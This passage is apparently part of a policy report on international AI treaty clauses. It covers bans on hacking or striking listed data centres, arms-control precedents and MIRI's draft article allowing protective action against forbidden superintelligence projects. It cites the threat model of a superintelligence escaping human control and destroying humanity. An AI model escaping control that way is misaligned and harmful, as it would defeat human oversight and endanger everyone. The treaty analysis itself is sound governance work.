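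States that treat unauthorized access as unlawful have fewer ways to respond to it than it seems. Kurosaki describes the access rule as a firewall that allows states to invoke countermeasures, but the AU's common position expressly leaves open whether countermeasures are lawful in cyberspace. An African state whose AI company suffers a break-in could therefore show a clear breach without knowing whether it may lawfully take countermeasures. France accepts countermeasures only by the victim state, so it couldn't take them on another state's behalf.

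### What a treaty could add

Governments don't seem close to settling these disputes for cyber operations in general. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes four years of talks open to every UN member. The final report in 2025 recorded diverse views on sovereignty and state responsibility. Russia, China and Iran were among the states that wanted a new binding agreement, while many others thought existing law was sufficient.

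An AI treaty could settle the question for a much smaller set of computers, for instance by adding a consequence to the earlier first-step sample:

> A Party that enters another Party's registered training systems without consent breaches this treaty, whatever the effects. The injured Party, and any Party it asks for help, may respond with proportionate measures short of force.

The clause's first sentence sets an agreed threshold. The UK objects to a general sovereignty rule because states haven't clearly established one, and an express promise would meet that objection. The United States could accept the clause and still maintain that remote operations elsewhere aren't unlawful in themselves. But both would give up a valuable source of intelligence, since their agencies could no longer lawfully break into a rival's registered systems to see what it was training.

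The second sentence sets an agreed consequence. The victim could respond without first showing damage or coercion, and its allies could help. The parties could also decide in advance whether the victim must give notice, and whether a proportionate response may include disrupting the offender's training runs.

The exception for forbidden projects would change the law too. Today a state generally commits no breach by training a dangerous model, so other states have no right to take countermeasures against it. If it had promised not to train the model, they might have that right. But a treaty can't so easily authorise protective missile strikes. Many lawyers regard the ban on force as a rule that states cannot contract out of, and lawyers disagree about whether a state can validly consent years in advance to an attack on its own territory. Even if it can, its consent would not entitle the parties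 to bomb a data centre in a country that never joined the treaty.

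## Triggers tied to a first listed act

A treaty with a first-step trigger could avoid most of these disputes by listing the sites it protects and the acts it forbids. States have used similar provisions in arms control treaties to protect spy satellites and nuclear plants.

### A sample clause

The one-sentence sample in the earlier table leaves a lot open. A fuller version, also invented, might read:

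A treaty could make the first act against a listed site a breach, whatever the act's purpose or effect. On 1 January each year, and within 14 days of any change, each party would give the others the coordinates of the data centres it wants to protect and of the substations and cables that serve only them. No party, and nobody acting on its instructions, would be allowed to strike, enter, remain in, alter or disconnect a listed site without the written consent of the party that listed it.

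Most of these phrases are there to prevent a particular argument:

- "Wishes to protect" lets each state choose its sites. The clause doesn't protect a site that the owner leaves out.
- "Substations and cables that serve only them" covers the substation attack that the shorter sample missed. The word "only" stops a state from listing a city's whole power grid.
- "Acting on its instructions" covers contractors and hired hackers. A state that merely tolerates criminal hackers isn't in breach.
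- "Enter" needs a definition, because anyone on the internet can send a message to a server. It could mean logging in, running code or reading data that the owner hasn't made public.
- "Remain in" applies to agencies that are already inside a system when the treaty takes effect. Without it, they could stay for years without committing a new act of entry.
- "Written consent" allows for inspectors, and for foreign customers who rent computers at the site.
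- "Whatever its purpose or effect" means that a state that broke in to fix a safety flaw has committed the same breach as one that corrupted the run.

The list of protected sites should probably be much shorter than the list of regulated sites. The draft treaty that accompanies the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regulates any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Three eight-chip servers in one building would count. A limit that low may make sense for monitoring, but using it for protection would cover many universities and small companies. An intelligence agency that broke into one of them for unrelated reasons could breach the treaty without knowing it.

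### Two precedents

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited the defences of the United States and the Soviet Union against nuclear missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance by national technical means, which are a state's own intelligence tools, such as satellites (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017) and other sensors. In Article XII, each party promised "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification" of the other. The promise has no test of motive or damage, so on its face, either destroying a satellite or deliberately blinding it for a minute would break it.

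Article XII does not define "interfere" or "national technical means", and it protects those means only when a state uses them "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". The two sides set up a joint Standing Consultative Commission, rather than a court, to discuss doubtful cases, including "unintended interference".

The ban seems to have held fairly well. In 1975, American officials examined signs that someone might have tried to blind US satellites over the Soviet Union and concluded that fires along broken gas pipelines were the cause. Both sides had good reason to comply, since each relied on satellites that the other might attack in return.

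However, the treaty's exit clause had a discretionary trigger, which was much looser than its ban on interference. A party could leave at six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and withdrew in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. It left to build missile defences, but its withdrawal also ended the treaty's protection for satellites. An AI treaty with a similar exit clause would also let a state give notice, wait six months and then attack.

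The other precedent is an agreement of only three articles that India and Pakistan signed in 1988. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) traces the agreement to Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, which made Pakistan fear for its own nuclear sites. Each country must refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, 1988). Every 1 January, they must also tell each other the latitude and longitude of their nuclear sites. In 2026 they did so for the 35th year in a row (News On AIR, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026), less than eight months after fighting each other in May 2025.

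The India-Pakistan agreement doesn't quite set a first-step trigger. The words "aimed at" make purpose part of the test, so an accidental hit is not a breach. The agreement also protects "any" nuclear installation, apparently whether or not its owner has listed it. Yet *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, an overview from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a pledge not to attack listed facilities. It is a little worrying that such a short text leaves room for this disagreement.

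The agreement does not provide for inspections or a way to settle disputes. In *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement*, Dalton (2017) reports that Indian and Pakistani analysts consistently say the lists are incomplete, and that some suggest each state has left out a uranium enrichment plant. Dalton thinks both states almost certainly leave out their nuclear weapon storage sites.

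There is no public record of either state deliberately attacking the other's nuclear sites. Akhtar and Neog think the agreement's narrow scope has been critical to its success, and they stress that its ban is unconditional. By contrast, the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect nuclear power stations but not other nuclear sites, and that protection ends under specified conditions. Dalton, however, argues that any stabilising influence the agreement had wore off long ago, and that both militaries would probably target weapons-related sites in an escalating conflict, whatever they had promised.

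The record fits either view, because India and Pakistan have other reasons for restraint. Both have nuclear weapons, and radioactive fallout could drift back over the attacker's territory. A wrecked data centre produces no fallout, so an AI treaty would have to rely more on the promise itself.

### The case for a fixed line

Under the sample clause, an accuser has to prove that the site was on the list, that someone committed a listed act there, and that the accused state was responsible. Both sides hold a copy of the list, so the first point should rarely be disputed. An effects-based clause would also require proof of the extent and cause of the damage, and a threat-based clause would require an estimate of what might have happened.

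Even a simple test leaves open who was responsible. A separate 1991 agreement between India and Pakistan includes a three-nautical-mile separation rule. In September 2026, after warships from the two countries collided, India accused the Pakistani ship of breaching that agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). The collision shows that the ships came within three nautical miles of each other, but not which one closed the distance.

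Another argument for a fixed line comes from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued that enemies who can't negotiate openly can still keep to a limit if each expects the other to recognise it, and that conspicuous limits are the easiest to recognise. One of Schelling's examples was poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" is a simple limit, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances. If one side goes slightly past a limit on a sliding scale, the other can't tell where it will stop.

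A "no entry" rule has the same advantage over a rule of "no outage longer than 24 hours". A 24-hour limit is no more natural than one of 12 or 48 hours, and a state that causes a 20-hour outage stays within it while inviting its rival to cause a 23-hour one.

However, Schelling's argument is weaker here. Armies in Europe had largely refrained from using gas on the battlefield during that war, so "no gas" described what they were already doing. Intelligence agencies constantly break into foreign networks, so "no entry" would be a new line, and many agencies would be violating it on the day the treaty took effect. The most conspicuous line in peacetime is probably between breaking into a data centre and blowing it up. A short list of sites might make the new line easier to see by separating them from millions of other computers, but nobody has tested this.

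A fixed line also leaves less room for pretexts. Under Article VI of the ABM Treaty, new early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. In 1983, American satellites photographed a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Its location and direction were easy to check, and they broke the rule. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, a purpose the treaty's agreed statements exempted. This exception let them dispute the breach until 1989, when the Soviet government admitted it. The rule on location alone would have settled the argument quickly.

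### The conflict with intelligence gathering

An access ban covers ordinary espionage as well as sabotage, and many governments would consider that a serious defect. Kurosaki notes that in 2015 hackers took the background records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. American officials suspected China, but a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft "honorable espionage work". Under an access ban, a government whose hackers copied records from a listed training site would be in breach, even if they changed nothing.

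A fairly good reason to accept this result is that a spy and a saboteur need much the same access. A developer that finds an intruder in control of a training server can't easily tell whether the intruder wanted to read files or corrupt the model, and may have to halt the run to find out. The sample clause also covers far fewer computers than the African Union's access rule, so agencies could still spy on ministries, armies and unlisted laboratories.

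Verification is a harder problem. In 1972, satellites could count missile launchers without anyone entering a site. Satellites can also photograph a data centre and measure its heat, but this doesn't show what the chips are training. The draft treaty that accompanies If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies therefore counts "cyber" capabilities among national technical means, alongside satellites and signals intelligence. A treaty could combine that definition with the sample clause and a ban on interfering with verification. An agency that broke into a rival's listed site to measure a training run would then be using a protected means of verification and committing a forbidden act.

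That draft's definition covers only verification "consistent with this Treaty", so the access ban would presumably take precedence. The ABM Treaty's wording would be worse. It protects only lawful means of verification, so France would consider the break-in unprotected, while the UK could say that no rule forbade it.

An exception for read-only entry would legalise the theft of a model's weights, because copying them is a form of reading. The victim would also have to establish exactly what the intruder did, and a first-step trigger should avoid that kind of dispute.

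A more promising approach is to offer protection in exchange for inspection. A state that lists a site would have to admit inspectors or accept what the same draft calls chip-use verification, which shows whether particular chips are doing acceptable or prohibited work. In return, other states would stop breaking into the site. They could still watch it by satellite and use any means they liked against unlisted sites. This division suits verification fairly well, because a state hiding a forbidden project would be foolish to put it where inspectors visit.

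Someone could still cheat at a listed site, for example by disguising a forbidden run as permitted work. Other states would depend on the inspections to catch this, having given up an independent way to check them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how reliable chip-use verification is. Until states have tested it, the United States and China would probably hesitate to call off their hackers.

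### What a list reveals and leaves out

A list of protected sites could become a list of targets if the treaty collapses. Dalton notes that the India–Pakistan agreement in theory favours the more transparent state, because the other side has promised not to attack the sites that state declares. In practice, neither state will risk declaring sites that matter to its military operations.

The danger is probably smaller for large commercial data centres because they are hard to hide. Ukraine found Yandex's sites without a treaty. A treaty could also limit what the list discloses. The India–Pakistan agreement requires coordinates but, as NTI points out, no details of what happens at each site. An enemy would still learn from a bare list which of a country's many data centres the government most wanted to protect. A state could obscure this by also listing some unimportant ones.

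Governments would, however, have the same reasons to leave military AI sites off the list as India and Pakistan have to leave off their weapons stores, so some of the sites they value most would be unprotected. A treaty could copy the word "any" from the 1988 agreement and cover unlisted sites too, but then an attacker could breach it without knowing the site existed. That wording would also protect secret projects from the states trying to find them. Leaving unlisted sites unprotected gives their owners some reason to declare them.

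States may also have very different numbers of sites. Dalton faced this problem in proposing to add large dams to the India–Pakistan agreement, because India had 5,102 of them and Pakistan had 163. Dalton suggested that each country declare an equal number, perhaps its 50 or 75 most important. In an AI treaty, equal lists might persuade the state with fewer data centres to join, while leaving most of its rival's data centres unprotected.

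A more basic objection is that a state can do harm while avoiding every act on the list. Under the sample clause, it could plant false material on public websites that a developer uses for training data, or put pressure on a chip supplier in a third country. The ABM Treaty had this problem because it defined a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In 1985, the Reagan administration argued that the treaty's limits on development and testing didn't apply to space-based weapons that used new technologies, such as lasers. Several of the treaty's negotiators objected strongly.

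The parties can close gaps by updating the list. The ABM Treaty provided for a review every five years, and its joint commission could consider amendments. But a state that benefits from a gap has no reason to close it. India and Pakistan have never widened their agreement, and according to NTI, Pakistan has repeatedly rejected Indian proposals to extend it to civilian and economic targets. Akhtar and Neog warn that adding more threats and types of infrastructure could make the agreement too cumbersome to be useful.

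A catch-all phrase such as "or any act of similar effect" would cover many acts the list omits. It would also add an effects-based standard to the list, and most disputes would probably be about that phrase.

### Accidents and small breaches

A trigger that ignores purpose treats an accident as a breach. During the fighting in May 2025, India sent armed drones to search for radars around Sargodha, a Pakistani air base. About 10 kilometres to the north are the Kirana Hills, where reports place an underground nuclear storage facility. In August 2026, India's former chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, said that these drones circle for about two hours and then come down if they find no target. One of them "must have come and hit one of those hills", he said, according to NDTV's *Weather Saved Pak's Skardu Base During Op Sindoor*. He seems to be inferring a strike rather than reporting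 a known one. Pakistan rejected the claim and said that none of its strategic assets had been compromised, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026).

If Chauhan is right, India didn't breach the 1988 agreement, because it hadn't aimed at the hills. Under the sample clause, the same event at a listed site would be a breach, which could be dangerous if a breach gave the victim an immediate right to retaliate. KP Fabian, a former Indian diplomat, told IANS (2026) that Pakistan might have read the drone's movement as a deliberate plan to attack the hills. Pakistan's denial shows a problem with protecting unlisted sites, because Pakistan couldn't have accused India of a breach without confirming that the hills contain something nuclear.

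One remedy is to treat any listed act as a breach but require the victim to take it to a joint commission before responding. The ABM Treaty's parties could take unintended interference to such a commission. Somebody would still have to judge whether the act was an accident, but that judgement would affect only the response, so the attacker couldn't use it to deny the breach. A graduated clause could also attach milder consequences to smaller breaches.

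An exemption for trivial acts would be more damaging to the design. Kurosaki cites the legal scholar Chircop, who argues that a violation of sovereignty requires more than minimal harm. If a treaty adopted that test, the parties would have to decide whether an intruder who logged in for one minute and copied one password had done more than minimal harm, when that password might later open the whole system. A numerical exemption, say for visits of under ten minutes in which the intruder copies and changes nothing, would be less vague. But the victim would need a complete record of the intrusion to show that it fell outside the exemption, and a skilled agency would learn to stay under the time limit.

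A duty to give notice might work better. A state that entered or hit a listed site by mistake would avoid a breach if it told the owner within 24 hours and handed over its records. This is easy to check. Chauhan's explanation came about 15 months after the event, too late to reassure anyone during the fighting. Some agencies would still stay silent because they didn't know where their software had spread or because an admission would expose their methods. A saboteur could also corrupt a run and then report an accident. The treaty could deny the excuse to anyone who caused lasting damage, but the parties would then be arguing about effects again.

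## Triggers tied to a threat

A list of forbidden acts suits the ban on interference better than the exception to it. A state that wants to stop a forbidden AI project may have to act on signs of danger before anyone can prove what the project is, and a threat-based trigger allows this. The most detailed example is Article XII, on protective actions, in the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

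*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dates from September 2025. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised text that November, and a conference version of the paper followed in July 2026 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). Both the draft and the revision define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

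### Article XII step by step

Suppose State A's intelligence agency reports that State B, another party, has hidden 20,000 AI chips in a disused mine and will soon start a forbidden training run.

A may act if there is "credible evidence" that B "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" work aimed at superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Neither version defines credible evidence, and A doesn't need anyone's approval, so in practice A's government decides whether a report from its own spies is credible. "Imminently intends" is awkward because "imminently" should describe the training run rather than the intention, which B presumably has already. "Intends to begin within 30 days" would be clearer, though A would rarely know B's schedule that well.

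Even with such evidence, A should take protective action only as a last resort, after trying measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But A need not try these first in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a training run that is about to start is nearly always time-sensitive. The action must also be necessary and proportionate. A would struggle to justify bombing the mine if it could stop the run by cutting the mine's power cable.

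The permitted means include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", and it may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory, changing B's government or pursuing wider military aims.

A must publish a statement at the start, or "as soon as security permits". The statement must explain the purpose, identify the targets and commit A to stopping under stated conditions. It doesn't have to include evidence, which is a serious omission because the trigger depends on evidence.

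A must stop once the treaty body certifies that the forbidden work has ended, or once B verifiably gives up or destroys the chips. A can also decide for itself that the threat is over.

The parties promise not to retaliate against a "measured" protective action, but only if it meets the article's requirements. If A strikes B, B will almost certainly say the strike didn't meet them, and B will have to decide how to respond before anyone has ruled on the question.

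The Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, reviews the action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can require extra monitoring of A, make A give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or even recommend protective action against A.

Article XII also covers states that never joined, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes the same escalation for them as for parties: sanctions, then cyber operations, then seizing or disabling hardware. A state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and others may still act against it later if it races for superintelligence. This closes the gap in the ABM Treaty, whose protection ended when a party left, but a state that joins must accept a risk of attack that it cannot escape by leaving.

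### What changed in November 2025

The article kept its number and most of its wording. The important changes are outside it and concern who runs the agreement and who supplies the evidence.

| Point | September 2025 draft | November 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council; most decisions by majority | At first only the United States and China; decisions by consensus |
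| Approval of monitored training runs | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Needs a majority of the Council | Needs consensus in the Council |
| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The US and China receive it |
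| Review of a protective action | The Council reviews it and reports to a conference of all parties | The Council reviews it; there is no such conference |

The November text also drops "shall" in several places. For example, parties "do not regard" a protective action as provocative, where before they "shall not". Treaty drafters normally use "shall" to mark an obligation, but MIRI probably didn't mean to weaken the article, since its May 2026 *Summary* still describes the article's conditions as obligations.

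There seems to be no 2026 revision of Article XII. The conference paper keeps the same compute limits, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) still uses the November text. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* lists no new draft up to September.

### How compute limits feed the finding

Nobody can observe an "aim" of developing superintelligence, so the drafts set limits on training compute, which can be measured. They ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them openly.

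Both versions require the parties to presume that AI development aims at superintelligence if it lacks explicit authorisation and violates the limits in Article IV.

Suppose a company in State B has 1,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example. It tells nobody about its training run.

- **After about 7 hours** the run passes 10^22 FLOP. B should have reported it before it began, but until now it could have passed for one of the small runs that need no report.
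- **Over the next four weeks** the run is unlawful because it is undeclared, but it is still below the ban. The presumption probably doesn't apply, although someone could argue that the monitoring line is also one of the "limits". On the narrower reading, a state that wants to act under Article XII has to show the company's aim in some other way, perhaps from its code or its attempts to hide the chips.
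- **After about 29 days** the run passes 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption applies. An accuser now has to show only that the run exists, that it is this large and that nobody authorised it. Neither version says whether B may rebut the presumption by proving that the model is harmless.

With 100,000 chips, the same run would cross the monitoring threshold in about four minutes and the ban threshold in about seven hours. The drafts' dispute procedure gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. In five days, those chips could do about 17 times the amount of training that crosses the ban threshold. According to the annotations, the timetable is aggressive to encourage parties to wait for a ruling, but it is much too slow for a large cluster.

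The presumption makes part of the threat test a rule, in Kaplow's sense. The presumption will often be wrong. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chatbot model. If a company repeated that run under the treaty without permission, the parties would have to assume it was trying to build something that could destroy humanity.

MIRI reasonably argues that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a low limit leaves some margin in case dangerous capabilities appear unexpectedly. This justifies stopping and inspecting a run that passes the limit. It is a weaker reason for bombing the data center, because passing the limit is poor evidence that the particular run is dangerous. Dangerous training can also fall below the limit.

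In both versions, the head of the technical body may also change the compute limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days without the Council's approval. A run could therefore be lawful one day and presumed to aim at superintelligence the next. A sensible treaty would give runs already in progress a short period to stop before the presumption applied to them.

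A training run that hasn't started has used no compute to count, so A would have to judge "imminently intends" from chip purchases, new power lines, intercepted messages or an informant's report. Each of these could have an innocent explanation.

### Imminence in the law of self-defence

Article XII presents protective action as an application of the existing right of self-defence under the UN Charter. Lawyers have long disputed how far ahead of an armed attack a state may use that right.

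The traditional formula comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An army could probably meet this test if it had seen enemy bombers take off, but it could not if it had only seen its enemy build a bomber factory.

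Middle East Eye reports that Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, distinguishes three views of when a state may act in self-defence. The strictest allows a state to act only after an attack. An intermediate view allows anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack. The loosest allows preventive self-defence against a danger that may develop later, which Milanovic considers unlawful under the Charter.

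Much of the argument is about what "imminent" means in the intermediate view. It can mean that the attack is about to happen. On a wider reading, it means that the enemy has the capability and intent to attack, and that the present is the "last window of opportunity" to prevent it. Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* describes a school of thought that applies the wider reading to weapons of mass destruction and also considers the enemy's record of hostile acts and whether there are alternatives to force. Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog, describes a demanding version in which the enemy must have made an irrevocable decision to attack. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) rejects the last-window test altogether.

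None of these readings fits Article XII well. Even the wider reading requires an enemy that intends to attack, but a government that trains a superintelligence may believe the system will be safe and good for everyone. If the system then kills people, that would be an enormous accident. Article XII avoids this problem because it applies when forbidden *work* is about to begin, which could be years before anyone is harmed. This makes it much closer to preventive self-defence than to the *Caroline* test.

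A treaty might still justify this approach because B would have promised not to do the work. But breaking that promise would normally justify only countermeasures, and calling the response self-defence doesn't make the breach an armed attack.

### Osirak and Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487*, the UN Security Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. All 15 members, including the United States, voted for the resolution.

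The resolution noted that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found them satisfactory. The Council therefore considered the attack a serious threat to the whole inspection system. The same concern applies to AI, because a state has less reason to admit inspectors if its data centres can pass every inspection and still be destroyed by a foreign air strike. Article XII doesn't address this problem. It could bar protective action against a site that had recently passed inspection, unless the attacker first gave the inspectors its new evidence and they couldn't get access within a day.

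Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel told the Security Council that Iran's nuclear and missile programmes posed an "existential and imminent threat", according to Just Security, an American legal forum. Karnavas, in *THE ISRAELI STRIKE ON IRAN*, summarises the underlying argument as being that the threat would become irreversible, because nobody could neutralise Iran once it had nuclear weapons. Experts quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* found "no evidence whatsoever" that Iran intended an imminent nuclear attack.

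Some lawyers used the last-window test to defend Israel's strikes. *Rethinking Immediacy in Israel's Right of Self-Defense* (Lovitky, 2025) avoids imminence and justifies the strikes as a response to Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024. Both arguments were available, which shows how hard it is to confine a state to a single trigger. If a treaty lets governments act against forbidden AI projects, a government with weak evidence of one can instead call its action a response to an old cyberattack.

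The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 stretched the idea of imminence further. According to Khachatryan's *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026), they launched nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, killing Iran's supreme leader and much of its military command. The American ambassador told the Security Council that any analysis of imminence "must account for" decades of Iranian conduct, starting with the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran after the 1979 revolution, and that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures (United States, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative*, 2026).

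Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, by a lawyer who helped draft earlier letters of this kind, disputes both claims. Shortly before the war, Rubio said that Iran was "not enriching right now". The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat". Omani mediators had expected technical talks to continue the following week. An opportunity to kill the supreme leader reportedly determined the timing.

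The American letter would have been a weak protective action statement under MIRI's draft, because it set no conditions for stopping. Killing a head of state would also go well beyond disabling hardware. Article XII is stricter than recent practice in these respects. But its trigger requires "credible evidence" and its last-resort clause requires that alternatives have failed, and the United States made very similar claims on both points.

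The annotations to Article XII cite the June 2025 strikes as a precedent, along with the Stuxnet sabotage in Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, but they don't mention Osirak. MIRI uses these examples mainly to show that powerful states do attack weapons programmes. They don't show that the law allows such attacks, and the Security Council's unanimous vote in 1981 to condemn the Osirak strike is fairly good evidence that it doesn't.

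### The case for acting on a threat

The main argument for a threat-based trigger is that some harm can't be undone. If State B builds a superintelligence that escapes human control, an effects-based trigger, like deterrence by retaliation, would operate only after the disaster, when there might be nobody left to respond. The annotations in *If Anyone Builds It* compare the danger of a single superintelligence outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. If one accepts that comparison, it makes no sense to wait for proof before acting.

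The irreversibility argument for early action is stronger for superintelligence than for an Iranian bomb, if MIRI is right about the danger. Several states have had nuclear weapons for decades without using them, partly because their enemies could retaliate. A government can't deter a misaligned AI this way, and the developer may not realise that the system is dangerous.

MIRI also argues that if governments come to fear superintelligence, some will attack a rogue project whatever the treaty says. Writing the exception into an explicit article at least lets a developer know what to expect and sets limits on the attacker. *The Coalition* (2025), by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, goes further and compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance, in which former enemies join forces against an urgent common threat.

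### Bad intelligence, pretexts and striking early

The intelligence may be wrong. Evidence about AI is also harder to interpret than evidence about nuclear weapons. Inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium, but 20,000 chips in a mine look much the same whether they are training a superintelligence or running a weather model. A's spies might learn that the chips exist and that B has hired well-known researchers without learning what B is training.

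The November text makes this worse by requiring consensus for a short-notice inspection. If American agencies suspect a Chinese site, China can block the inspection. The United States then has only its own intelligence, which it may be unwilling to publish. Under the September draft, eight votes in a full 15-member Council would be enough to send inspectors.

Pretexts are a separate danger, because a state can have good evidence and still act from the wrong motive. A government that is losing the AI race will want to find that its rival has broken the limits. Unlike the "imminently intends" standard, the presumption helps guard against pretexts by requiring a specific fact that outsiders may be able to check, namely a run above 10^24 FLOP.

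A threat-based trigger can also push states to strike early. The earlier formula, *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*), was for a case in which interference would reliably stop the project and waiting was not an option. Suppose instead that A can strike now or wait for inspectors who will settle whether the project is dangerous. Let *s*₀ be the probability that a strike now would stop a dangerous project, and *s*₁ the probability that a strike after the inspection would.

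If A strikes now, its expected cost is *p*(1 − *s*₀)*M* + (1 − *p*)*F*, which counts both a strike that fails and a strike on a harmless project. If it waits, it never attacks a harmless project, so the expected cost is *p*(1 − *s*₁)*M*. Striking now is cheaper when

*p* × *M* × (*s*₀ − *s*₁) > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

In an invented example, *p* is 30 per cent, *M* is 100 and *F* is 20, so the right-hand side is 14. If waiting reduces the chance of success from 90 to 60 per cent, the left-hand side is 9 and A should wait. If waiting reduces it to 30 per cent, the left-hand side is 18 and A should strike, although the project is probably harmless. The evidence is the same in both cases, so A's decision changes only because waiting reduces the chance of success by more.

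B can make the same calculation. If it expects a strike, it has a reason to scatter its chips or move them underground, even if its project is lawful. Doing so lowers *s*₁ and makes B look guilty.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between the United States and China. In the model, a deal survives only if either country would still have time to respond after discovering that its rival has secretly pushed ahead. The response is to restart its own development, not to attack. A country that could still catch up has less need to strike, so a treaty that preserves this time also weakens the case for protective action.

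The drafts preserve some of it by requiring parties to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in declared sites. Chips at a known site will still be there next week, which keeps *s*₁ high and means a state loses less by waiting. The annotations note that the 2015 nuclear deal confined Iran's working centrifuges to Natanz and Fordow, and that Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. MIRI offers this as evidence that concentration makes it easier to strike a state that breaks the rules. A government considering joining might conclude from the same example that complying would make its own data centres easier to attack.

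### Whether later review can restrain an attacker

Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the most favourable test of reviewing an attack after it happens, because the facts were clear, Israel admitted responsibility and no permanent member of the Security Council used its veto. The Council called on Israel not to repeat such attacks and considered Iraq entitled to redress, but its resolution imposed no sanctions and specified no amount of compensation. In 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States, which had voted to condemn the Osirak attack, joined in.

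On 11 March 2026 the Council adopted a resolution demanding that Iran stop attacking its neighbours, with 13 votes in favour and China and Russia abstaining. Khachatryan notes that the resolution did not mention the strikes that had started the war, because the United States could veto any criticism of itself. The self-defence claim also did not keep the war within its original purpose. A ceasefire took effect in April, but the United States soon blockaded Iranian ports after negotiations failed, and it bombed Iran again in July after Iranian attacks on tankers. Khachatryan argues that by then both sides were enforcing their own interests and calling it self-defence.

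MIRI's November text would probably repeat this problem. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so if the United States destroyed a Chinese data centre, it could block a finding against itself and veto a certificate from the technical body that the threat had ended. Taking away the attacker's vote would prevent this, but in a council of two it would leave China alone to judge an attack on China. Review would work well only against a state outside the Council, and a weak state is the least likely to attack an AI superpower.

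The September draft does better because decisions are made by a majority of 15 members, and the permanent members of the Security Council have seats without a veto. A majority could find against the United States or China and demand that it give up chips, which would hurt a government that had attacked to protect its lead in AI. Either country might refuse to obey. Neither version lists compensation for the victim among its remedies, though even the Osirak resolution recognised it.

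A review also needs evidence, and a successful strike may destroy it. Once A has burned out the chips in B's mine, the Council may never learn what they were being used to train. A treaty could require A to deposit its evidence with the technical body in a sealed file before acting, and the Council would open the file afterwards. This would delay the strike by a few minutes at most, and it would stop A from basing its justification on whatever it found later.

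The treaty could also demand more evidence for more destructive action. Cutting a site's power does far less harm than destroying it, so *F* is smaller and weaker evidence can justify a power cut. If *M* is 9 and *F* is 1 for a mistaken strike, the original formula requires a 10 per cent probability of danger. If *F* is 0.1 for a mistaken power cut, the formula requires about 1 per cent. A could cut the power on credible evidence, but would need either an inspectors' report or B's refusal to admit inspectors before it destroyed anything. After a power cut, the chips and their records would survive for the Council to examine, and B could restart from its last checkpoint if A was wrong. This would work only while A could keep the power off, and B might have generators in the mine.

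## Triggers left to judgement

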